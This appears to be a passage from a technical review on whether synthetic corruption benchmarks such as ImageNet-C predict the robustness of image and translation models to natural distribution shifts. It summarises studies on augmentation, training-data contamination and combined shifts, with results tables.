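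Each of the forty corruptions thus had a list of forty overlap scores. A clustering program grouped corruptions with similar lists, and the researchers settled on six categories. Five are spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions, and the sixth is a mixture. Tests on 21 other models supported the grouping, as accuracy drops under two corruptions from the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions from different categories.

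They then made 1,000 benchmarks of each design from randomly drawn corruptions, and correlated the models' average drop on each benchmark with their drop on five natural test sets. Four of these sets were described earlier, and the fifth, ImageNet-Sketch, consists of drawings.

| Natural test | 6 corruptions from 2 categories | 6 corruptions from 6 categories | 18 corruptions from 6 categories | ImageNet-C |
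|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.667 | 0.701 | 0.729 | 0.642 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.635 | 0.678 | 0.707 | 0.565 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.691 | 0.751 | 0.785 | 0.857 |
| ObjectNet | 0.695 | 0.757 | 0.796 | 0.807 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.651 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.641 |
| Mean | 0.668 | 0.716 | 0.748 | 0.702 |

With the number of corruptions fixed at six, spreading them over more categories raised the correlation on all five natural tests. Balance across categories also helped, as benchmarks of twelve corruptions had an average correlation of 0.740 when each category supplied two and 0.680 when the selection was most uneven. Part of the reason is probably statistical, since six measures that each correlate weakly with natural robustness, and barely with one another, predict it better when averaged than six nearly identical measures do.

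It seems a developer can make a synthetic benchmark somewhat better just by choosing corruptions that have little in common. But each image still gets only one corruption, so the experiment doesn't show whether applying several to the same image would predict better still.

The differences are also small for a sample of 21 models. If the models are treated as a random sample, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.87. Comparisons between benchmarks are more precise because all of them use the same models, but another 21 models might not reproduce a gap of 0.046 between the eighteen-corruption benchmarks and ImageNet-C. The gap also isn't consistent across test sets, since ImageNet-C did better on ImageNetV2 and marginally better on ObjectNet. Laugros and colleagues don't explain the ImageNetV2 result.

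### Why the two studies disagree so much

On ImageNetV2, Taori and colleagues report a correlation of 0.24 with corruption robustness, while Laugros and colleagues report 0.857 with ImageNet-C. The results differ this much even though both groups used trained ImageNet models and the usual corruptions.

The results seem to differ mostly because the two studies correlated different quantities. Laugros and colleagues used raw accuracy drops, which they note is fair only if the models have comparable ordinary accuracy. They say they verified this, but their models range from a ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram photographs, and Taori and colleagues list networks of those types at 69.8% and 84.2% ordinary accuracy. More accurate models tend to lose less on both corruptions and new photographs, so the two drops will correlate even if corruption robustness has no bearing on natural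 robustness. Taori and colleagues subtract this shared trend before computing correlations.

In an earlier dispute over video, Gu and colleagues reported correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video and accuracy under changes of brightness, hue and saturation. After controlling for ordinary accuracy and cleaning the videos more carefully, Taori and colleagues found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.5. They also found that a model trained on saturation changes lost only 1% accuracy under altered saturation, compared with 12% for a plain model, but that the two lost similar amounts on video, 18% and 19% respectively.

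Ordinary accuracy can't fully explain the drops, though. If it did, a model's drops under blur and under colour distortion would be correlated, but Laugros and colleagues found almost no correlation between categories. The choice of models must matter too. Laugros and colleagues used 15 models with a robustness intervention and the 6 plain networks those models came from, whereas Taori and colleagues left all standard models out of the correlation and included many near-variants of a single intervention.

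The right calculation depends on the question. A conservation group choosing between two finished models wants the one that will identify more animals correctly in the next valley, whether through robustness or general accuracy. Raw scores are fine for that. But the group already knows each model's ordinary accuracy, so a corruption benchmark helps only if it adds to what that accuracy already predicts.

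### What corruption scores add to ordinary accuracy

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues tested this on a much wider range of data in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022). They took nine kinds of network already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on new tasks, which is how most people build an image classifier. They formed 172 pairs from 36 datasets, using one dataset in each pair for training and the other, which was naturally shifted, for testing. The pairs included camera-trap photographs from different locations, clip art paired with sketches, and medical images. They trained more than 31,000 networks and also applied 17 corruptions to each ordinary test set.

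Error on corrupted images was strongly correlated with error under natural shift, but error on the ordinary test set was a slightly better predictor. Wenzel and colleagues then used a regression for each pair of datasets to predict shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy, and found that corruption scores explained only a little of the regression's error. A factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities behind many measurements, gave a similar result. Ordinary accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images loaded on the same factor, while performance on natural shifts had an additional factor that corruption scores hardly reflected.

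Real shifted data did much better. Accuracy on other natural shifts within the same task was the strongest predictor of accuracy on the shift of interest, and it kept considerable predictive value after adjustment for ordinary accuracy. If the conservation group has cameras in several valleys, it should hold one valley back as a test, because it will learn more from that than from images with artificial fog.

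This result is an average, and there are exceptions. Corruption scores were more informative for models trained on artificial images, such as clip art or simulated scenes, and tested on real ones than for models trained on real images and tested on artificial ones. Corrupted images were also useful for judging calibration, that is, whether predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

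The wider range of data also weakens a premise of effective robustness, that a baseline can predict shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy. On some dataset pairs, shifted accuracy rose steadily with ordinary accuracy. On others, networks with nearly the same ordinary accuracy varied widely under shift, all the networks failed under shift, or there was no pattern, as with two camera-trap locations. Researchers dispute what the linear trend on ImageNet means, but across the 172 pairs, higher ordinary accuracy never systematically went with lower accuracy under shift.

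These correlations don't measure the size of a gain. Two tests could rank every model identically, with a correlation of 1, even if a ten-point gain on one corresponded to a one-point gain on the other. Wenzel and colleagues provide a rough comparison of gains by testing networks trained with and without augmentation on full datasets. Augmentation cut error on corrupted images by 6.6 points and error under natural shift by 2.0, while ordinary error hardly changed. Augmentation therefore did improve robustness to natural shift, but the corruption test overstated the improvement by a factor of about three. This ratio is an average for two methods, RandAugment and AugMix, and could be quite different for others.

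### Evidence from newer models

The strongest recent case for synthetic tests is still the street-scene comparison by Agnihotri and colleagues, who conclude that "we do not need to go into the wild" to capture shifted images. Their own breakdown makes this hard to accept. Performance under artificial brightness changes correlated at only 0.270 with performance in real night scenes. Artificial frost, at 0.680, predicted performance in real fog much better than artificial fog did, which suggests that close physical resemblance doesn't drive these correlations. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), from the same group, extends the testing to 76 models that label pixels and 61 that locate objects. It again endorses synthetic corruptions as a proxy, but uses real bad weather only for the pixel-labelling models.

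A mismatch between the synthetic and real versions of one corruption may matter more in systems that build on their own earlier output. *Failure or Drift?* (2026) makes this point about robots that map their surroundings with a single camera, where one bad position estimate distorts later ones. It therefore compares synthetic and real corruptions by when methods fail and how they rank, without requiring the errors to be equal in size.

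Image recognition results since 2025 mostly agree with those of Taori and colleagues. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, alongside versions hardened against adversarial attacks. The hardened versions did worse than plain CLIP on difficult natural images in most cases. Adversarial training had similarly lowered accuracy on video frames in 2020.

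*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compared vision transformers, a newer type of network, at matched levels of skill. Its ranking of training methods on natural shifts did not hold on ImageNet-C, where a network trained from scratch scored 0.722 and a fine-tuned one scored 0.755. Both scored above all three fully trained networks that had learned by imitating another network's attention patterns (0.707 to 0.712). This evidence is weak because it includes only one network trained from scratch and one fine-tuned network. Small differences are also hard to trust, since one of the imitating networks gained 6.1 points on ImageNet-C just by finishing its training schedule.

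For models trained on web-scale data, the older correlations may no longer apply in either direction. Li and colleagues tested 58 models and found that the better ones scored close together near the top of a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but their scores on LAION-C varied widely. Among nine models trained on the same web collection, scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C and about 10 on other common robustness tests. When ImageNet-C scores are this close together, they are of little use for predicting natural robustness, even if it is related to corruption robustness.

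## Training on artificial changes and testing on real ones

A controlled experiment can show what makes a model robust, which comparing finished models can't do because they differ in too many ways. Researchers train the same network twice, once on ordinary photographs and once with artificially altered copies added, then test both versions on corrupted images and on real images unlike the training data. If the altered copies improve results on the corrupted images but not on the real ones, the corruption test has overstated the progress.

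Hendrycks and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind, in reply to an early version of Taori and colleagues' paper. Their results are the main evidence that synthetic tests can predict real robustness, but they also include some cases where the tests clearly failed to predict it.

### Four sets of real images

The experiments used four new datasets, all made up of unmodified images:

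- ImageNet-R: 30,000 paintings, cartoons, origami figures, tattoos, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's own annotators had instructions to accept photographs only, so a network trained on ImageNet has seen very few pictures like these.
- StreetView StoreFronts: shopfronts of 20 kinds of business. The 200,000 training images show shops in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019, all taken with one camera system. Each shifted test set changes the country, the year or the camera.
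- DeepFashion Remixed: photographs of clothing. Each of the eight shifted test sets changes the garment's size in the picture, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom.
- Real Blurry Images: 1,000 photographs from Flickr, found by searching for the name of an object together with the word "blurry".

Hendrycks and colleagues also introduced DeepAugment, a data augmentation method that distorts training photographs by passing them through a damaged neural network. The network normally reproduces an image, either after compressing it or at a higher resolution. DeepAugment damages it at random, for example by setting some weights to zero, reversing their signs or altering the signals between layers. The resulting pictures are distorted but still recognisable, and the classifier trains on them along with the originals. The choice of network doesn't seem to matter much, since a version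 built on untrained networks with random weights worked about as well.

DeepAugment works best together with AugMix, an earlier method that applies random sequences of simple alterations, such as shifting the image or reducing its number of tones. Neither method uses the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

### Better on paintings, but not in France

On ImageNet-R, a plain ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of the pictures. DeepAugment reduced this to 57.8%, and DeepAugment with AugMix reduced it to 53.2%. General accuracy can't explain the gain, because the error rate on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes was 7.9% for the plain network and 8.0% for the one with both methods. The training pictures also didn't need to look like art. Style Transfer, which repaints photographs in the styles of artworks, reduced the ImageNet-R error rate to only 58.5%, slightly worse than DeepAugment alone.

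Augmentation helped much less on the storefronts. The plain network's error rate roughly doubled, from 27.2% in the training country to 56.7% in France, and no augmentation method narrowed that gap by even one point. AugMix was the most accurate, with error rates of 26.6% and 55.4%. DeepAugment, the best single method on ImageNet-R, raised the error rates to 30.5% and 59.1%.

On clothing, most methods improved the score under shift, but only about as much as they improved the ordinary score. The plain network scored 77.6 out of 100 on ordinary test photographs and averaged 55.1 on the shifted ones. AugMix raised these scores to 80.4 and 57.3. The gap between the two scores was 22.5 points for the plain network and between 22.1 and 23.4 for every other method. Random Erasure, which deletes rectangles from training images to imitate hidden objects, raised the score on heavily hidden garments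 only from 41.2 to 42.6. Style Transfer, which has nothing to do with hiding objects, raised it to 43.2.

These failures help distinguish the realism claim from the combination claim. The clothing and storefront tests each change one recorded property, so the methods failed even without a mixture of shifts. A change of country brings many visual changes with it, but a change in how much of a jacket is hidden is about as close to a single factor as real photographs allow.

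### Artificial blur and real blur

ImageNet-C includes four artificial blurs (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), so the blurry photographs are the most direct check on its realism. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50 and several variants of it, with each variant's change from the plain ResNet-50 in brackets.

| Training or design | Mean error on four artificial blurs | Error on real blurry photographs |
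|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 65% | 58.7% |
| Speckle noise added in training | 62% (−3) | 56.9% (−1.8) |
| Self-attention (relates distant parts of an image) | 62% (−3) | 56.5% (−2.2) |
| Style Transfer | 61% (−4) | 56.7% (−2.0) |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K (about ten times the labelled data) | 59% (−6) | 54.8% (−3.9) |
| DeepAugment | 55% (−10) | 54.2% (−4.5) |
| AugMix | 54% (−11) | 54.4% (−4.3) |
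| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% (−20) | 51.7% (−7.0) |
| Adversarial training | 74% (+9) | 71.6% (+12.9) |

The methods rank in almost the same order in both columns. DeepAugment and AugMix swap places, as do self-attention and Style Transfer, but the two methods in each pair differ by only 0.2 points on the real photographs, or two pictures out of 1,000. The method that does best on artificial blur also does best on real blur.

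The strongest combination reduced error by 20 points on artificial blur but by only 7 on real blur, so the artificial test overstated the improvement by a factor of about three. Wenzel and colleagues found much the same for augmentation across a wider range of datasets.

About two thirds of the gain from pretraining on more data carried over to the real photographs, compared with about two fifths of the gain from AugMix. This fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that scores are most inflated when the training alterations resemble those in the test. AugMix shifts images, which can imitate motion blur, and its largest improvement was on motion blur, where the error rate fell from 61% to 46%. With so few methods compared, this evidence is only suggestive.

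The real blurry photographs may differ from ImageNet in ways other than blur. Blurry pictures on Flickr may also be dark or badly framed, so the results don't necessarily show that artificial blur is a poor imitation of real blur. The plain network and the one trained with both methods each get about 24% of ordinary ImageNet photographs wrong. Artificial blur adds about 41 points to the first network's error rate and 21 to the second's, so the training removed about half of the added error.

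The real photographs have no sharp versions, so the same calculation isn't possible for them. If both networks would have got 45% of the photographs wrong even without blur, then blur accounts for only about 14 points of the plain network's errors, and removing 7 is again half. In that case the other network would handle real blur as well as it handles artificial blur, and most of its remaining errors would have causes that a blur test doesn't cover. The 20-point gain would still be a poor predictor of the benefit to a user.

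### What the two groups agree on

Taori and colleagues accepted the ImageNet-R result. In the main text of their final paper, they report that DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness (accuracy beyond what the network's ordinary accuracy would predict) of 11.2 points, slightly higher than the 10.2 given earlier. They also found that other approaches could do better. Models trained on extra data reached up to 29.1 points, and one adversarially trained model reached 22.7 and was 5.7 points more accurate on ImageNet-R than the same model without adversarial training. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, however, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had done worse than the plain one, with an error rate of 68.6%.

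Hendrycks and colleagues present their results as evidence against the hypothesis that robustness interventions cannot help with natural shifts. In the final version of their paper, Taori and colleagues make a weaker claim, that current interventions are "often (but not always) ineffective" on the natural shifts tested, so some of the dispute was about a claim that the final paper doesn't make.

By then the two groups agreed on most points: augmentation can improve robustness to some natural shifts, no method tested helps with all of them, and researchers should test on natural shifts as well as synthetic ones. Neither group wanted to abandon corruption tests, and Taori and colleagues say explicitly that they don't want their findings used to argue for ending such research.

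They still differed in how much credit to give ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and colleagues call their results "a resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which seems too strong. They sorted interventions into four families: larger networks, self-attention, varied augmentation and pretraining on more data. By their own summary, all four helped on ImageNet-C and on the blurry photographs, but only larger networks and augmentation helped on the renditions in ImageNet-R, and none helped on the clothing. Gains on ImageNet-C therefore reliably predicted gains only on real blur.

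### Typing errors in translation

The same question arises for text, where artificial errors are even easier to make. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, trained translation networks on text with artificial errors and tested them on errors people had made. The artificial errors included hitting a neighbouring key and scrambling all the letters of a word. The human errors came from sources such as Wikipedia's edit history and essays by language learners.

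A program altered transcripts of talks in French, German and Czech for the test, replacing every word it could with a recorded misspelling of that word, which changed about 40 to 50% of the words. This is still a synthetic shift by the definition used here, because the researchers inserted the errors, even though the errors were real.

The table gives BLEU scores for translation from French to English. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation, and higher scores are better.

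| Errors in the training text | Clean text | Neighbouring keys | Scrambled words | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 17.4 |
| Neighbouring keys | 38.5 | 38.9 | 1.1 | 16.9 |
| Scrambled words | 39.5 | 3.1 | 39.7 | 16.6 |
| Neighbouring keys and scrambled words | 39.2 | 38.2 | 39.1 | 18.7 |
| Human errors | 28.8 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 36.0 |

Training on neighbouring-key errors raised the score on such errors by more than 30 points but slightly lowered the score on human errors. Training on both kinds of artificial error made the network good at both but improved its score on human errors by only 1.3 points. Transfer was far worse than for blur, where the real gain was at least a third of the artificial one. The score of 36.0 after training on human errors probably overstates the benefit, since the misspellings in the training and test texts came from the same lists.

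Belinkov and Bisk looked through about 40 of the German errors to see why. About a third were phonetic errors, such as a word written as it sounds, and another third were missing letters. Their artificial errors included neither kind.

*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) showed that a wider mix of artificial errors in training can help with human ones. The researchers added random deletions and insertions to the usual swaps and substitutions. On German text with as many human errors as the lists allowed, the score rose from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering half of the points lost to the errors. For Czech, the recovery was about a fifth. Deletions mattered most, since the German score reached only 15.0 without them. So artificial training errors can help with real ones if they include the right kinds, which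 people identify by examining real errors.

The benefit also depends on how many errors the text contains. When only 2.4% of the German words contained errors, the same training raised the score by 0.2 points, and on clean text it lowered the score by 0.7. On unaltered Reddit posts it made no clear difference, with one direction of translation between English and French gaining half a point and the other losing half a point. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that misspellings are a small part of what makes such posts unusual. The posts also contain slang, new names, emoticons and deliberate abbreviations, such as "catho" for "catholique". A typing-error test therefore measures a real but small part of the problem.

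*Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) compares small models trained for one pair of languages with newer, large multilingual and general-purpose models. When translating clean text from English to French, the small model scored 87.7 on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, and GPT-3.5 scored 88.8. Peters and Martins estimate that swapping two letters in every word would lower the small model's score by 71 points and GPT-3.5's by only 4.5. The models that withstood artificial errors also did better on real social media text, which is evidence in favour of the artificial test.

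None of the openly available models in the comparison were trained specifically for robustness. Size alone doesn't explain the improvement either, since two multilingual models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters performed very differently on text with swapped letters. The large models' training text may have contained many typing errors, but Peters and Martins leave the cause open.

### Models that have seen it all before

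An early result in Hendrycks and colleagues' appendix raises the same suspicion about image models. They compared two versions of a large network, ResNeXt-101, one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix and the other pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures. The augmented version did better on ImageNet-C, with a mean corruption error of 44.5 against 51.7. But it did far worse on ImageNet-R, with an error rate of 47.9% against 24.2%, and on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, with an accuracy of 11.5% against 45.4%. Anyone choosing between them by ImageNet-C score would have picked the worse network for both natural tests.

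However, the Instagram network's success on ImageNet-R may not reflect robustness, because Instagram is full of drawings and other artwork. Hendrycks and colleagues said they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for that network. Most large image models now train on pictures from the web, so the same doubt applies to them.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this by removing artwork from the training data in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled thousands of web images by hand as natural photographs, renditions or ambiguous, then trained a classifier on them to sort a collection of about 200 million images. At least 7.9% of the collection, or 16 million images, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. They then trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, from scratch on 57 million images that the classifier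 had marked as natural, and again on a random sample of the collection of the same size.

| Training images (57 million each) | Accuracy on natural photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random web sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on them, while its accuracy on photographs rose slightly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues use the term "domain contamination" for training data that contain the same kind of image as the test, even if they contain none of the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), the same group had removed only the training images most similar to the test sets, and CLIP's performance barely fell. They later found that about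 11 million renditions had remained in that training data.

A benchmark of real images can still become outdated, as ImageNet-R has. The strongest result in favour of synthetic tests, the 10.7-point gain on ImageNet-R, came from networks trained only on ImageNet. Augmentation may not help as much when a model has already trained on millions of paintings.

The evidence of contamination is less direct for corruptions. Li and colleagues easily found blurred, noisy and compressed pictures in LAION, a large web collection. They also found that current models did much worse on LAION-C, which uses unusual distortions, than on ImageNet-C. LAION was about 40 from ImageNet-C and about 70 from LAION-C on a standard measure of distance between sets of images.

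The test's difficulty is weak evidence that it is unfamiliar to models, because Li and colleagues adjusted their strongest distortions until either people or a typical model could do no better than guess. Better support comes from *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024), which compared models trained on real photographs with models trained on computer-generated images, where noise and blur are rare. CLIP's accuracy fell from 68.3% on clean images to 44.1% under shot noise, while the accuracy of its counterpart trained on generated images fell from 55.1% to 19.9%. Generated images also differ from real ones in other ways, so exposure to noise may not fully explain the difference.

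Some web-trained models still do poorly on ImageNet-C. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy of just 25.7% for plain CLIP, ranging from 13.0% under Gaussian noise to 55.0% under brightness changes. By contrast, *SwordBench* (2026), which tests ways of steering image models' internal representations, found that only two of 19 corruptions, both noise, consistently lowered accuracy across models. The 40 models that Li and colleagues compared all scored at least 60% on the full benchmark, but the study included only models that reached that level, and many had further training on ImageNet.

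LAION-C provides evidence that web-trained models have gained more than familiarity with the old corruptions. The best model, from the EVA family, averaged 67.5% on the new distortions, compared with 19.9% for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. The best of 19 people in a laboratory experiment scored 55.2%. However, some of the models' success may come from shortcuts. At its strongest, the "stickers" distortion covers about 92% of the object, so a model that still names the object correctly is probably using the background.

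Li and colleagues also tested the effect of exposure by training one large model further on images with the LAION-C distortions. Its average accuracy on the benchmark rose from about 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 99.8% to 99.2%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had removed renditions from a web collection and retrained, but Li and colleagues did not do the same with blurred and noisy pictures. Doing so would show how much of a modern model's score on ImageNet-C comes from having seen such pictures before.

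If the conservation group's cameras produce blurred photographs, a model that learned to handle blur from web images is as useful to the group as one that handles blur without having trained on it. But the first model's ImageNet-C score is weak evidence of how it will handle a condition that was rare in its training data, such as an animal lit from one side by an infrared flash.

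## Experiments that combine several shifts

The experiments in this section vary how many things change at once while keeping the kind of image the same, so they can test the combination claim separately from the realism claim, which comparisons between corrupted and natural photographs cannot do. Such experiments are less common than single-factor tests. *TESTNAV* (2026), which searches through combinations of alterations within a fixed testing budget, notes that well-known tests of language and code models largely apply one kind of alteration at a time, as ImageNet-C does.

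### Corruptions on top of one another

Mason and colleagues trained networks on clean images and on images with one of six corruptions: altered contrast, blur, noise, inverted colours, a 90-degree rotation or a swirl. They then tested the networks on 160 combinations of these corruptions, including all 30 ordered pairs. The images were handwritten characters, small photographs of ten kinds of object, and the faces of 388 people.

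They compared three approaches:

- standard training on all seven kinds of image
- contrastive training, which also pushes the network to represent a picture in the same way whatever its corruption
- a modular design, in which a separate block of layers learns to undo each corruption inside the network

On single corruptions, all three methods came close to the accuracy of a network trained and tested on clean images. Accuracy fell as the number of corruptions rose. With standard training, the networks scored far above chance on pairs and fairly well on sets of three, but rarely beat chance on five or six. Contrastive training helped only a little. The modular design had the best average in every case except pairs of corruptions on faces, where contrastive training was slightly ahead.

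Some of this decline reflects lost detail rather than how networks combine what they have learned. A blurred, noisy, swirled picture may be unrecognisable to anyone. But inverting the colours and rotating the picture destroys no information, since a program can reverse both steps exactly. Neither standard nor contrastive training reached clean-image accuracy on any pair, including reversible pairs like this one. The networks handled each change almost perfectly by itself, so the shortfall must come from the combination. This is about the most direct evidence possible for the combination claim, although the networks also lost the least accuracy on pairs.

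The modular design would be hard to use outside the laboratory, because someone has to specify which corruptions each image contains. Its results also depended heavily on where the blocks were placed in the network. Mason and colleagues ran everything with three random seeds and based their main results on the one they called "most pedagogical". With another seed, the modular design did substantially worse on faces.

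They also tried cleaning up the image itself, using a chain of networks that each remove one corruption. This did relatively poorly on images with two or three corruptions, but often beat every other method on images with more. A test that stopped at pairs would have missed that the best method for two corruptions was not always the best for five.

### Familiar values in unfamiliar combinations

A test image can combine familiar features in a way that never appeared in training. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) trained networks on, for example, small hearts and large squares, then tested them on large hearts and small squares. Other tests used sizes or positions between the training values or outside their range.

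The networks had to report the value of every factor behind an image, such as the object's size, colour and position. The score for factor $j$ was

$$R_j^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}_j}{\sigma_j^2},$$

where $\mathrm{MSE}_j$ is the average squared error and $\sigma_j^2$ is how much the factor varies across the dataset. A perfect network scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

Schott and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models using 17 approaches. Their four datasets were flat shapes (dSprites), objects in a computer-drawn room (Shapes3D), faces altered by a generative network (CelebGlow), and real photographs of objects mounted on a robot's finger (MPI3D). Scores generally fell when the test images had values outside the training range or new combinations of training values, whatever the architecture or amount of supervision. They fell most on the real photographs. On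 Shapes3D, however, the networks did well on new combinations and in-between values, and on the faces their scores fell only slightly.

Schott and colleagues suggest that Shapes3D is easy because the floor, walls and object are always in about the same place, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot. In the robot photographs, the network must first find the object. If that is right, a combined test can be unrealistic in the same way as a single-factor one, and a network that handles new combinations of colours in Shapes3D may not handle them in a real scene such as a forest.

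Another experiment by Schott and colleagues supports testing one factor at a time. When only one factor was outside the training range, the networks misjudged that factor but remained about as accurate on the others as on familiar data, though with much more variation. For example, a network shown a larger heart than any it had seen in training misjudged its size but not its position. The errors were mostly confined to the changed factor, as a tester would want when adding up results from separate tests. But the experiment used only one unfamiliar factor at a time, so it's unclear whether errors stay confined when there are two.

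The errors were predictable. Given a size beyond the training range, the networks usually predicted one closer to the training average. Different architectures also made similar mistakes. Their predictions on unfamiliar factors correlated at 0.57 or more on three of the four datasets.

### Two shortcuts at once

Much larger interactions appear when a network can rely on shortcuts. In the car pictures from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, described earlier, the task is to tell urban cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. Li and colleagues made 8,000 training images in which the background and the object beside the car each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both cues are therefore misleading in only 20 of the training images (0.25%). In the 500 test images, every combination of car, background and object is equally common.

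The ordinary network scored 97.6% on images with the training mix, but only 28.4% when both cues were misleading. The subtraction rule used earlier predicts 71% from the network's accuracy drops with one misleading cue, and the multiplication rule predicts 73%. Both predictions were too high because, when only one cue was misleading, the other had been making up for it.

The table shows the points lost by some of the other networks.

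| Training method | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| AugMix | 10.3 | 12.1 | 70.2 |
| CutMix (patches of one image pasted into another) | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| CF+F (augmentation that edits the misleading cues) | 16.0 | −0.4 | 19.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble (separate final layers for each known shortcut) | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

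On the separate tests, AugMix's average loss was two points lower than that of ordinary training, which looks like modest progress, but it did slightly worse than ordinary training when both cues were misleading. The background test alone would understate the progress made by CF+F, which did no better than ordinary training on that test but cut the loss by 50 points when both cues were misleading.

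Despite these mismatches, the separate tests are still informative. Across all 14 networks in this comparison, the sum of the two separate losses correlates with the joint loss at about 0.80. Much of that correlation comes from the best and worst networks, and it falls to about 0.57 without CutMix and Last Layer Ensemble. The separate tests were much worse at predicting the size of the joint loss, since the sum underestimated it for all 14 networks.

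The study found that reducing the loss from one misleading cue can increase the loss from another. When Li and colleagues gave a method called group DRO labels for the object, the loss from a misleading object fell from 11.0 points to 0.5, but the loss from a misleading background rose from 15.4 to 31.4. The joint loss, measured when both cues were misleading, still fell from 68.8 to 54.9, as it had with background labels. With labels for both cues, the same method reduced the joint loss to 16.4 points, but ordinary accuracy fell by six points.

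Methods that try to detect shortcuts without labels were sensitive to how long the network had trained. After one pass through the training data, an ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of cases and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, it relied on them about equally. EIIL, which infers the shortcut from a partly trained network, suppressed the background cue if that network had made one pass and the object cue if it had made two. Changing the number of passes could therefore reverse the result of a single-factor test, though the joint loss was similar, at 44.9 and 49.6 points.

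In 2026, Alavi found the same pattern on these images with another method, JTT, which gives extra weight to the training images that an early version of the network got wrong. JTT closed the background gap but widened the object gap to 16.4 points.

On ImageNet, the effect is harder to judge. Li and colleagues found that many training photographs of cardboard cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and that networks had learned to associate the watermark with cartons. Adding a transparent watermark to every test photograph lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. It also raised accuracy on cartons, by 30 points for a network whose last layer they had retrained in the ordinary way and by 36 points for one retrained with restyled textures. Li and colleagues count the larger gain as strengthening one shortcut while suppressing another. But ImageNet has only 50 validation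 photographs of each class, so the six-point difference amounts to three photographs.

A clearer case is SWAG, a network pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. When Li and colleagues retrained only its last layer, it lost 19.8 points on paintings and other renditions, while an ordinary network of the same design lost 50.4. But SWAG lost more when backgrounds changed, 10.4 points compared with the ordinary network's 5.4. These were separate tests, so they show a trade-off between single-factor scores but not the effect of several misleading cues in the same photograph.

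### Mixing different types of shift

Jeon and colleagues ran by far the largest of these experiments, training and testing more than 100,000 models. They compared 26 methods, from ordinary networks and data augmentation to large vision-language models, on 168 pairs of training and test data. In 165 of the pairs, they built the shift themselves out of three ingredients. With dSprites, where the task is to name a shape, these could be:

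- *spurious correlation:* nearly all training squares are red, ellipses yellow and hearts blue, with 1% of images breaking the pattern
- *low data drift:* the training data contain many yellow and blue shapes but few red ones
- *unseen data shift:* the training data contain no blue shapes at all

The experiments combine shifts by applying each type to a different property. For instance, the object's colour might correlate with its shape while one background colour is missing from training. With three properties to choose from, there are 9 ways to apply one type of shift, 18 to apply two and 6 to apply all three, which makes 33 training sets for each of five datasets. The other three pairs are real collections that already contain several shifts: wildlife photographs from new cameras, satellite images from other years and regions, and tumour slides from other hospitals.

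For the built shifts, every combination of properties is equally common in the test data. dSprites has 81 combinations, from small red squares on orange to large blue hearts on purple. The test data stays the same, so any difference in a method's score comes from the training data. But the proportions don't match any real use. If one of three background colours is missing from training, a third of the test images will have it, however common or rare it would be in practice.

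On average, combined shifts were harder than single ones, and three were harder than two. Spurious correlation was the main exception. It was the hardest single shift, harder even than the other two combined, and adding either of them to it barely lowered accuracy. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the harder shift in a combination dominates.

That may be partly because scores had little room left to fall. In the dSprites example, a network that judged shape entirely by the object's colour would get a third of the even test set right, which is no better than guessing. If a shortcut has already brought a network's score close to that level, a missing background colour can't lower it much further, even if it would lower a better network's score.

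The result also doesn't cover two spurious correlations at once, because Jeon and colleagues always combined different types of shift. On the car images, a second misleading cue raised the ordinary network's loss from 15 points to 69. Together, the two studies suggest that adding a rare or missing value to a strong shortcut does little further harm, while adding a second shortcut can do a great deal. *MiMu* (2025) hypothesizes that a weak shortcut may also draw a network away from a strong one and leave performance in between.

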